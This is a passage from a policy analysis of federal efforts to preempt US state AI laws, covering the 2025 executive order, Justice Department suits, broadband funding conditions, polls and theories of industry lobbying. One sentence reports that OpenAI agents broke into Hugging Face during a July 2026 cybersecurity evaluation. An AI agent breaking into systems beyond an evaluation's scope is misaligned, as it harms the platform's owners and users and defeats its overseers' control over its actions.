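Trump signed the order in December 2025, after Congress had failed to pass a moratorium. The first ground it lists for suing states is the commerce clause theory. Perault and Ramaswamy's article had appeared three months earlier, but the resemblance alone doesn't show where the White House got the idea. An order can't preempt state law, so this one gives federal agencies tasks meant to achieve some of the same results.

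| Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department: a published list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; unpublished on June 22 |
| Commerce Department: a notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Missed; "no final decision" on June 30 |
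| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a statement on when federal law overrides state rules that alter truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Missed; later proposed |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not triggered by June 22 |
| White House advisers: a recommendation for federal legislation | None | Published March 20, 2026 |

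Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force by memorandum and gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. Senator Ed Markey had already introduced a bill to block the use of federal funds for the effort. A second Justice Department task force, described in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), is responsible for coordinating the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

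The Commerce list is central to the plan because the broadband condition applies to the states on it and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication. It must at least identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Jung (2026), a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, found in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had not published the list as of June 22 and does not seem to have done so since. Jung wrote that the delay had left the FCC "in limbo".

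Both commissions would have a legal problem even if they acted promptly. An agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, and Congress never gave the FCC any clear power over AI models. The FTC does have power over deceptive business practices, and it would argue that a state forces companies to deceive customers when it makes them change a model's truthful answers. But a policy statement isn't a binding rule, and few state laws require such changes. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 proposal along these lines, apparently the FTC's, named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

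Under the order, the recommendation to Congress may not propose preempting state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the order leaves room to exempt other topics. The exemption applies only to that recommendation. Nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

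### What the lawsuits have achieved

By early December 2026, the Justice Department had taken two known court actions against state AI laws, both in cases that xAI started. In the first, xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024 on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional because it violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The department joined the case on April 24, making only the equal protection claim. In the Justice Department's statement (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

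The department made two equal protection arguments, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). It argued that a company liable for a system's unequal effects would have to adjust the results by race and sex, and that doing so is itself discrimination. It also objected that the act exempted systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Cooper and colleagues noted that the complaint did not mention the act's effects on other states. So in its first case, the department did not use the commerce clause theory that the order lists first.

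Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but no court ruled the act unconstitutional, and the department's announcement didn't mention the task force. The argument also wouldn't help much against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's law, which deal with catastrophic risk and have no rules on discrimination.

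The Minnesota case went worse for xAI. The state's nudification law, which took effect on August 1, allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation and holds a platform liable even if it didn't know what a user was doing. xAI sued in July on free speech grounds. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no side on whether to suspend the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department filed its statement despite the order's exemption for child safety, and the state says it is protecting people, including children, from sexual abuse.

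Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in early September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the "balance of harms tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). Frank left the serious First Amendment question for later. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also thought some of the law's language went too far.

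xAI had meanwhile sued on its own over California's AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries. A judge declined to block it, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026. Across the three cases, then, the one state law that a court stopped was a law whose enforcement the state had already agreed to pause. Jung, who supports federal preemption, concludes that litigation can't do the job, because each suit attacks one law and the plaintiff has to prove it unconstitutional.

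### The broadband money

The condition applies to the federal broadband program known as BEAD, which had about $21 billion left after states had planned their networks. The order would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks. It also directs agencies to consider similar terms for other grants. A state with a disfavored law could then have to sign an agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

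The legal basis for the condition is doubtful. According to Estrada (2025) in the Rutgers Law Record, the Constitution requires a condition on federal funds to be clear, related to the program, and not coercive. Clarity looks like the largest problem, because Congress created the program in 2021 without mentioning AI laws. Representative Doris Matsui made that point at a June 2026 hearing covered in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, who runs the responsible agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), answered that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", which is an argument that the condition is related to the program. Coercion would be hard to prove, because $21 billion divided equally among the 56 states and territories is $375 million each, which is small beside most state budgets.

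No state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. NTIA delayed guidance on the non-deployment money for every state, including those with no significant AI laws. In September it opened part of the $21 billion to new construction and promised guidance on other uses later (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). It then said that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). On September 30 senators of both parties, including Republicans from Maine and Louisiana, were still asking for it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

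California accepted its main broadband award in November 2026, while its AI law, SB 53, was in force. The state disputed some federal conditions, but the rules it wanted to keep enforcing concerned net neutrality and telephone companies' duty to serve everyone, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

### Did states hold back?

A threat to withhold federal money can influence states even if no one carries it out, and states that quietly drop a bill leave little evidence. Virginia may be an example. Its 2026 law on independent verification organizations only commissions a study, which a legislature worried about federal money might choose. But the state was already cautious, as Governor Glenn Youngkin had vetoed a broad bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, nine months before the order. Without statements from the legislators,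 it is unclear whether the study reflects the order, the state's earlier doubts, or a wish to learn more about an untested idea.

The effect of federal pressure is similarly hard to judge in Colorado. The state replaced its act three weeks after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit, and the pressure may well have helped. But Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser had both criticized the act for years, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

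The order did not stop legislation elsewhere. In the seven months after it, New York finished the RAISE Act, and Connecticut and Illinois enacted their own laws. If the order deterred any states, they were probably already hesitating.

### The White House framework of March 2026

The Trump administration's legislative framework for Congress is the fullest official statement of the case for a national law. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, distinguishes it from earlier White House documents on AI because it goes beyond strategy to ask Congress for specific legislation. The framework covers seven areas, including preemption, child safety, free speech, innovation and worker training, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework*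 (2026).

In its case for preemption, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposed state laws that burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it, and laws that punish a developer for someone else's unlawful use of a model. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning and their own use of AI.

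The recommendation to bar states from punishing developers for other people's misuse goes well beyond the argument given for it. Whether a developer should be liable when a criminal uses its model is a question about responsibility, and states decide such questions for other products sold nationwide. If enacted, the ban might override Minnesota's nudification law, depending on whether Congress treated that law as child protection or as a penalty on developers for what users do.

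In *Patchwork or Consensus*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) writes that the White House also defended the framework by citing the danger of "woke" laws in Democratic states. Hayden gives Colorado's act and New York's RAISE Act as the examples. Colorado's act at least concerned bias, but the complaint about ideology does not obviously apply to the RAISE Act, which is about catastrophic risk.

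The framework gives the least detail on what would replace the state frontier laws. In it, the White House asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, which follows from the claim about federal expertise. It also opposes a new federal AI regulator and proposes no equivalent of the safety frameworks and incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) notes the framework's warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. If frontier models are a national security matter, as the White House argued, Congress has a reason to impose duties on their developers, but the framework left Congress to decide what those duties should be.

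## The argument for leaving room to the states

If Congress does write the duties that the White House framework left open, it will also have to keep them current for as long as it bars states from writing their own. Opponents of preemption doubt that it can. Their case has five premises:

1. Congress acts slowly or not at all.
2. States see harms sooner and respond faster.
3. Laws that differ from state to state show what works.
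4. Several enforcers guard against a federal agency that does nothing.
5. A federal ceiling freezes the rules while the technology changes.

There is evidence for each of these, though some of it supports a narrower conclusion than leaving state AI laws alone.

### A slow Congress and a fixed ceiling

Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Consumer privacy is the usual comparison. Congress has tried repeatedly to pass a general privacy law but had not done so by June 2026, when J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen cited the failure in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). Twenty states had already passed their own privacy laws, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against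 blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

Congress's slowness is a problem for states only if it passes a preemption clause and then fails to revise the federal rules that come with it. A sunset clause would reduce that risk. Under the June 2026 draft, states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has no sunset, so its limits on state law would remain until Congress changed them.

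In a June 16, 2026, letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), state lawmakers wrote that the June draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers at a moment of rapid technological transformation."

The definition of a frontier model is likely to go out of date. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same capability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A state could respond by lowering its own threshold, but the ceiling in the July bill would prevent it from using the lower threshold to impose new reports or audits. Federal officials could not lower the bill's company-size thresholds either.

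This problem comes more from the drafting than from ceilings themselves. Congress could let an agency broaden or narrow the definitions, and the agency might well do so faster than state legislatures, many of which meet for only part of the year.

### Do states see harms sooner?

States are probably well placed to notice harms to consumers, because people complain to their state attorney general. In late 2025, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told congressional leaders that he had met parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbots (Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*). Connecticut regulated companion chatbots a few months later. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools in 2026, whereas the federal Take It Down Act addresses the images people publish.

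Acting fast can also produce bad laws. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 and replaced it two years later without ever enforcing it. Weiser conceded that the act had "much room for improvement" and that state action risked creating a patchwork of "unnecessary and burdensome costs". A defender of the states can fairly answer that Colorado corrected its own mistake, and that the same mistake in a federal statute would have affected the whole country.

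States have no such head start on frontier models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Attorneys general cited reports of the incident when they wrote to Congress in September to ask for federal oversight of safety testing, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They apparently learned of the break-in from public sources, like everyone else.

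### States as laboratories

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Nearly 300 state lawmakers made a similar argument in a November 2025 letter, which Pluribus News covered in *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation* (2025).

A state experiment is informative only if researchers can measure its effects and those effects stay mostly within the state. Rules for deployers can meet both conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of employers in Colorado and in a neighboring state use AI screening tools. A year after Colorado's new law takes effect, the share is 35 percent there and 42 percent in the neighboring state. Colorado's share fell by 5 percentage points, but would have risen by 2 if it had followed its neighbor's, so the law's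 apparent effect is a fall of 7 points. The comparison is imperfect because national employers may extend Colorado's procedures to applicants elsewhere, but researchers routinely deal with such problems.

Rules on how a developer trains a model are much less suited to state experiments. California's SB 53 affects a model that people in Ohio also use, so Ohio can't serve as the comparison group, and the experiment fails Brandeis's condition that the rest of the country bear no risk.

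The effect of a safety law on the risk of an AI catastrophe is also nearly impossible to measure. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year without the law and 0.5 percent with it, a decade with no catastrophe is about 90 percent likely without the law and 95 percent likely with it. Such a decade would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the law worked.

Defenders of the states can reasonably answer that state frontier laws test how regulation works in practice, which requires neither a catastrophe nor a control group. Officials can learn whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful incident reports or incomplete ones, and whether developers redact their safety frameworks so heavily that nobody can learn from them. From 2028, Illinois officials will also learn whether there are enough qualified auditors.

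Congress has already borrowed from the states. The main terms of the June draft, as Roll Call described them, closely follow California law, including its revenue threshold and reporting deadlines.

This shows that states are good at producing text for Congress to copy, but it does not yet show that Congress has learned from the laws' results. When Obernolte and Trahan released the draft, SB 53 had been in force for five months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. If the laboratory argument is right about frontier laws, it supports letting those laws run for a few years before replacing them. A federal ceiling that displaced Illinois's law now would do so before any audits had taken place under it.

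### More than one enforcer

A federal agency may fail to enforce a law because it lacks staff or because the president doesn't want it to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would hold the power to halt a dangerous model. The Commerce Department missed both of its March 2026 deadlines under Trump's own executive order on state AI laws.

A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). In their September letter, the attorneys general told Congress they were working to hold frontier developers accountable "under existing state laws" (ABC News). California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported.

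These cases are weaker evidence against preemption than they look. Attorneys general usually rely on generally applicable laws, such as consumer protection statutes, which both the June draft and the July bill would leave in force. Congress can also write one standard and let every state's attorney general enforce it, as the June draft would have done. Weiser recommends the same arrangement and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, as a model.

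Letting state attorneys general enforce a federal law protects against a federal agency that fails to act, but it can't make up for a weak standard, because the states would be enforcing the same weak duties. States would need the power to write stricter rules to fix that.

### Who opposes preemption, and on what terms

State attorneys general have written jointly to Congress at least three times. The Washington State Attorney General's Office counted 40, from both parties, who opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025. That November, 36 opposed a renewed attempt, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. The September 2026 letter had 26 signers.

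The last letter had fewer signers, but they asked for much more, including comprehensive federal regulation and international cooperation to pace AI development. The drop therefore doesn't show that opposition to preemption is weakening. Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire, whose Republican attorneys general had helped lead the 2025 letters, are not on ABC News' list of signers. Their attorneys general may have objected to the new requests and still oppose preemption.

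State legislators have been just as bipartisan. The 260 who signed a 2025 letter against the moratorium came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. The issue also divides Republicans. In Utah, a Republican-backed bill, HB 286, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for reducing harms to children and the public. The White House called it "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll*.

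These opponents want different things from Congress. Some reject preemption more or less outright. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, said that every state "should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Her Minnesota counterpart, Keith Ellison, wants federal regulation but insists that it not preempt state rules and that states be able to enforce it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

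Public Citizen called the June draft "disastrous" and said it did nothing about discrimination, AI companions or deepfakes while taking away the states' tools for dealing with them. The claim about the states' tools is overstated, since the draft would have left most state rules on the use of AI in place.

Others would accept preemption on certain conditions. Weiser is the clearest example. He wrote that the best framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" if the federal standard was robust and states could enforce it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

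Americans for Responsible Innovation is harder to classify. Its president, Brad Carson, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake", then welcomed parts of the FRONTIER Act but raised objections that a sponsor could address. His main objection was that preemption would start at once, while the market for outside audits would take years to build. He also objected that developers would make the first decision on whether to release a risky model (Americans for Responsible Innovation).

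The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, worries that a bill presented as a federal standard will really serve to preempt state laws. *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that weak standards written by industry "effectively function as a moratorium". That is true of any federal law that bars stricter state rules while requiring little itself, but it leaves open whether AI Now would accept a strong federal standard that also barred them.

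Labor groups also opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They might object less to a version with a clause limited to catastrophic risk, because unions care most about AI in hiring and at work.

### What the polls asked

Both sides cite polls, but the answers depend heavily on the choice offered. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted by Morning Consult, asked voters to choose between one national policy and fifty state ones. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, compared a federal ceiling, which state rules could not exceed, with a federal floor, which they could. The *Poll* from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, asked about blocking state laws without mentioning a federal standard.

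Two surveys came from organizations with less at stake: a Fox News survey that Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll*, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Poll and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet: 1,978 registered voters, November 2025 | "A single national development policy", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% to 29% |
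| Demand Progress: 1,529 likely voters, November 2025 | "A single national standard" that states can't add to, or "a minimum federal standard" that they can | 34% to 53%; 13% not sure |
| Institute for Family Studies: about 1,000 voters, November 2025 | Support or oppose adding to "a military spending bill" a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% to 57%; 24% not sure |
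| Fox News: 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg: 1,330 adults, February to March 2026 | Whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI | 52% to 15%; 33% not sure |

TechNet's poll is weak evidence that voters want a federal law that bars stricter state rules. Its question had no "don't know" option and left out the possibility of having both federal and state rules. In response to a later statement, 70 percent of the same voters agreed that national standards would help compliance and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

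Demand Progress asked the most relevant question near the end of a survey, after several questions that presented preemption as a Republican plan. Republicans preferred a single national standard by 46 to 38 percent. When the next question described a federal standard with transparency requirements, they favored letting states add rules by 44 to 40 percent. Republicans who switched between the two questions probably don't hold a firm view on preemption.

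Annenberg's wording is the most neutral, and its result weakens the claim that the public wants states in charge. But people can want Washington to lead and still want states to be free to go further. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that 73 percent of voters wanted both the federal and state governments to regulate AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 62 percent of respondents thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI.

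Together, the polls tentatively suggest more public support for a federal floor than for either a ceiling or leaving AI to the states. Only Demand Progress tested a floor against a ceiling, and a third of Annenberg's respondents had no opinion on who should lead.

### The floor as a compromise

Trahan's summary of November 2026 proposes a federal floor in place of the July bill's ceiling. Under a floor, if Congress sets a duty too low or the technology outgrows it, states can add to it without waiting for Congress. A floor does not correct rules that are too strict, whether Congress or a state wrote them.

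Industry objects that a federal floor can't guarantee a single standard, because it leaves every state difference above it in place. In *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the free-market think tank R Street Institute and its allies asked Congress for a limited period of preemption, arguing that it can secure "a single, predictable standard" while lawmakers work on a lasting framework.

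The stricter the federal floor, the closer it would come to the uniformity that the industry wants. If Congress copied California's law, New York and Illinois would keep their 72-hour deadlines and ownership statements, and Illinois would keep its audits. Developers would have a new federal law to follow and would still face almost all of the state requirements, so their compliance costs would be slightly higher than with no federal law. If Congress copied Illinois's law instead, most of the current differences between the state laws would stop mattering, because a company that met the federal standard would already meet nearly all of the three states' requirements.

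Even with a strict federal floor, states could add new duties the following year, and one state could set the rule for a model that the whole country uses. Anyone who thinks that is illegitimate will want some kind of ceiling, but someone who mainly fears that Congress will never update its own rules will prefer a floor because it leaves states this power.

Congress could also combine federal and state rules. It could require states to accept a copy of the federal incident report, which would cut paperwork while keeping stricter state duties in place. Or it could preempt a state rule only once an equivalent federal duty is in force, which would address Carson's complaint about timing and nearly satisfy Steinhauser's test.

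The Clean Air Act is a more ambitious model. It bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but lets California seek a federal waiver for stricter ones, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. A similar AI law would let one state keep experimenting while limiting how many sets of rules developers have to follow. But the state's freedom would depend on the federal government. In 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's waivers.

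## Why regulated companies ask for federal law

Companies usually resist regulation, but AI developers and their trade associations ask Congress for a new law. One theory is that they would prefer no regulation, but once states start to regulate, they see a single federal rule as less bad than differing state laws. A rival theory is that companies often want regulation regardless of what states do, because it can protect them from competitors.

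### Defensive preemption and its rival

*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), an article by E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian on how environmental law became federal, argues that the first significant federal air pollution laws came about partly because carmakers and the soft coal industry faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws. An industry in that position will be regulated either way, so it asks Congress for one federal rule instead of several state ones.

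DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), call this "defensive preemption" and add that state laws also lead supporters of regulation to seek federal law. Environmentalists want federal standards because a few states can't solve a national problem, and states that have already regulated want others to share the cost. Congress is more likely to act when both sides want a federal law at once, even if their reasons differ. That describes AI in 2026 fairly well, since 26 state attorneys general and the trade associations were asking for a national framework at the same time.

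Demand for a federal law doesn't guarantee that Congress will pass one. DeShazo and Freeman used climate change as their main example and expected Congress to adopt a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases soon, but it never did. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, blames regional interests, because most states relied heavily on coal or gas for electricity and would have lost out to those with hydroelectric and nuclear power. This obstacle is probably smaller for AI, because frontier AI rules would directly burden companies in only a few states.

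The economist George Stigler proposed the rival theory in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may seek from government: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it.

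The industries Stigler describes have no particular preference for federal law. In the early 1930s, railroads used state regulation against trucks, their new competitor. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

| | Defensive preemption | Stigler |
|---|---|---|
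| When companies ask for federal law | After states pass or threaten costly, differing laws | Whenever regulation would raise their profits |
| What they ask for | A uniform rule that displaces state law | Subsidies, barriers to entry, limits on substitutes, price controls |
| Evidence against the theory | Companies ask for federal duties before any state has acted | Companies ask for rules that leave entry open |

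The AI industry's record fits each theory at a different date. In May 2023, before any state had a law on frontier models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI. Microsoft asked for licensing in the same month, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Neither company had a state frontier law to escape, and a license is a classic barrier to entry, so Stigler's theory does better here. (A sincere worry about dangerous models would explain the request equally well.)

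Two years later the request was much closer to what defensive preemption predicts. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it had counted in state legislatures, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous." By then Colorado had passed its first AI Act, and California's legislature had passed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

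### Four earlier cases

California began regulating vehicle emissions in 1957. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), Congress authorized federal standards in 1965, mainly because a federal health official had testified about the trouble that differing state standards would cause carmakers. By 1967 several states were preparing to follow California, and the carmakers argued for a single national standard. Congress barred states from setting their own standards but let California seek a waiver. According to Stanford University's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle*, the carmakers' ally in the House, John Dingell of Michigan, had wanted federal rules to override California's too, and a committee dropped the waiver before the full House restored it. The industry got most of the uniformity it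 wanted, but the federal rules did not stay lenient. In 1970 the Senate took up a national standard that would cut emissions by 90 percent, and General Motors' president wrote that the company did not know how to meet it in time.

**Food labelling, 2016.** Vermont required labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016. Maine and Connecticut had passed similar laws, and legislators had introduced bills in 30 states (The Mountain Times, 2016). The food industry sued to overturn Vermont's law and also turned to Congress, where it first sought a weak federal rule. An early 2016 Senate bill would have replaced state labelling laws with a voluntary standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016), but it stalled because Democrats wanted mandatory labels. A week after Vermont's law took effect, the Senate passed a mandatory federal standard by 63 to 30 (Morgan Lewis, *One Step Closer to a National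 GMO Labeling Law*, 2016). The industry had long fought mandatory labels but supported the deal, while Vermont's senators called it weaker than their state's law (Fortune, 2016). The federal law, which President Obama signed at the end of July, nullified Vermont's and let companies disclose genetically engineered ingredients through a website link instead of words on the package (World Grain, *U.S. President signs GMO labeling bill into law*).

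States began regulating chemicals themselves because the federal government did little under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Rising compliance costs then led the chemical industry to seek strong federal preemption of state rules, and disputes over preemption defeated several attempts at reform, according to K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016). The compromise reached in 2016 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) new powers, deadlines and industry fees. It passed the House by 403 to 12, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, welcomed it (EDF, 2016). States may not act on a chemical that the EPA has found safe or has taken specific steps to control, but they may act if the agency misses a deadline, according to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future complains in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg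 Chemical Safety* (2026) that the law "unduly infringed" state authority, but concludes that states can still take the lead on many, if not most, chemicals.

California passed its privacy act in June 2018, and within three months the US Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, a trade group, published principles for a federal law that would override it. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2 in July 2022. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California then objected that the bill did not guarantee protections as strong as her state's, and it never reached the floor. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024, when the same committee canceled a vote on it. Disagreement over preempting state laws was a large part of why both bills failed. But business groups also opposed letting individuals sue, so they were not willing to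 accept just any federal law.

The timing in these cases mostly supports defensive preemption, since companies went to Congress after states had acted. The car case is a partial exception, because in 1965 a federal official seems to have mattered more than the industry. The cases fit Stigler's theory less well, because the main request in each was for uniform rules and did not include a direct limit on new competitors. The chemicals law comes closest to such a limit, because the EPA must now make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale.

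These four cases are a small sample, however, and each is known for a fight over preemption, so they were likely to fit the pattern. Insurers lobbied Congress in the 1940s to keep state regulation, after the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to them. Industries seem to favor regulation by whichever level of government suits them, and state laws make federal regulation more attractive only when those laws are costly.

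To get preemption, the food and chemical industries also accepted more federal regulation than they had wanted. State laws gave them a reason to compromise, since some were already in force and more were coming. If AI companies behave similarly, they should become more willing to accept federal audits after January 1, 2027, when the New York and Illinois frontier AI laws take effect.

### One rule or a weak rule?

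A company that asks for federal law can want a single rule, a weak rule or both. The American Prospect (2017) describes preemption as "a neutral tool" that Congress used well in the Voting Rights Act, which overrode state laws that restricted minority voting. It says Congress misuses preemption when an industry persuades lawmakers to replace strong state programs with a weak federal one.

The state laws an industry attacks don't show whether it wants weaker rules or only uniform ones. Weaker state rules cost companies almost nothing extra, so even a company that cared only about uniformity would complain about the tougher ones. Critics often infer a motive from these complaints anyway. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* notes that industries almost always complain of a patchwork when state requirements are tougher than federal law, and concludes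 that they really want weaker rules.

Asking which federal rules a group would accept helps show why it wants federal law. A group that only wants uniformity should accept a strict national rule, such as one that applies Illinois's annual audits to large developers in every state. If it refuses, it objects at least partly to the content of the rule. A federal floor is a less useful test. States could still add to it, so a group may refuse it simply because it wants uniformity. If a group accepts a floor, it cares more about having a federal minimum than about having a single rule.

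The motives can be hard to separate, as they were for carmakers. EDF (2008) pointed out that their trade group was still warning of a "patchwork quilt" in 2004, although carmakers faced at most two sets of standards. Designing cars to two standards costs more than designing to one. But General Motors had opposed the strict national standard in 1970, which suggests that the industry never objected only to the number of rules.

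### What the trade associations would accept

Of the main AI trade associations, ITI has given the best evidence that it is willing to accept a strict rule. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the June 2026 House draft and looked forward to working with Congress "to advance preemptive federal AI legislation." The draft's audits would have been more frequent than any state's. But praising a discussion draft commits ITI to very little, and Shaw also reports that ITI and its members have lobbied for voluntary safety standards and limits on developers' liability.

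Most of ITI's members do not train frontier models, so the audits would have cost them nothing, while the draft's ban on state rules about the development of *any* AI model could have helped them. Their support is therefore weak evidence that companies would accept strict duties on themselves.

The draft's opponents included groups representing other parts of the industry, the Washington Examiner reported. Some may have objected to the audits, while others may have wanted broader or longer preemption. Only an objection to the audits would show that a group wanted weaker rules.

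CCIA's defense of a moratorium suggests that it would accept preemption before any federal duties existed. Such uniformity would at first mean having no AI-specific rules, though CCIA's position does not show that it would reject a strict national law.

The US Chamber warned of heavy job losses if every state applied the same law, Colorado's original AI Act, so it was objecting to the rule itself rather than to differences between state laws. NetChoice's argument in Connecticut that a new AI law would duplicate existing ones suggests a similar objection, since by that reasoning a federal law would be nearly as redundant as a state one.

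The associations would presumably all dislike the floor that Trahan proposed in November 2026, because they have asked for a standard that overrides state law. Their reaction to it will therefore reveal little about their motives. Their response to a bill that combined full preemption with Illinois-style audits would reveal much more, because an association that opposed it could no longer cite differing state laws as its reason.

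### Where the companies differ

Anthropic has gone furthest toward accepting strict rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument," and proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede state laws. In September 2025, with no federal standard imminent, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 but said it still preferred federal action to a patchwork of state laws. Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* goes much further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training runs.

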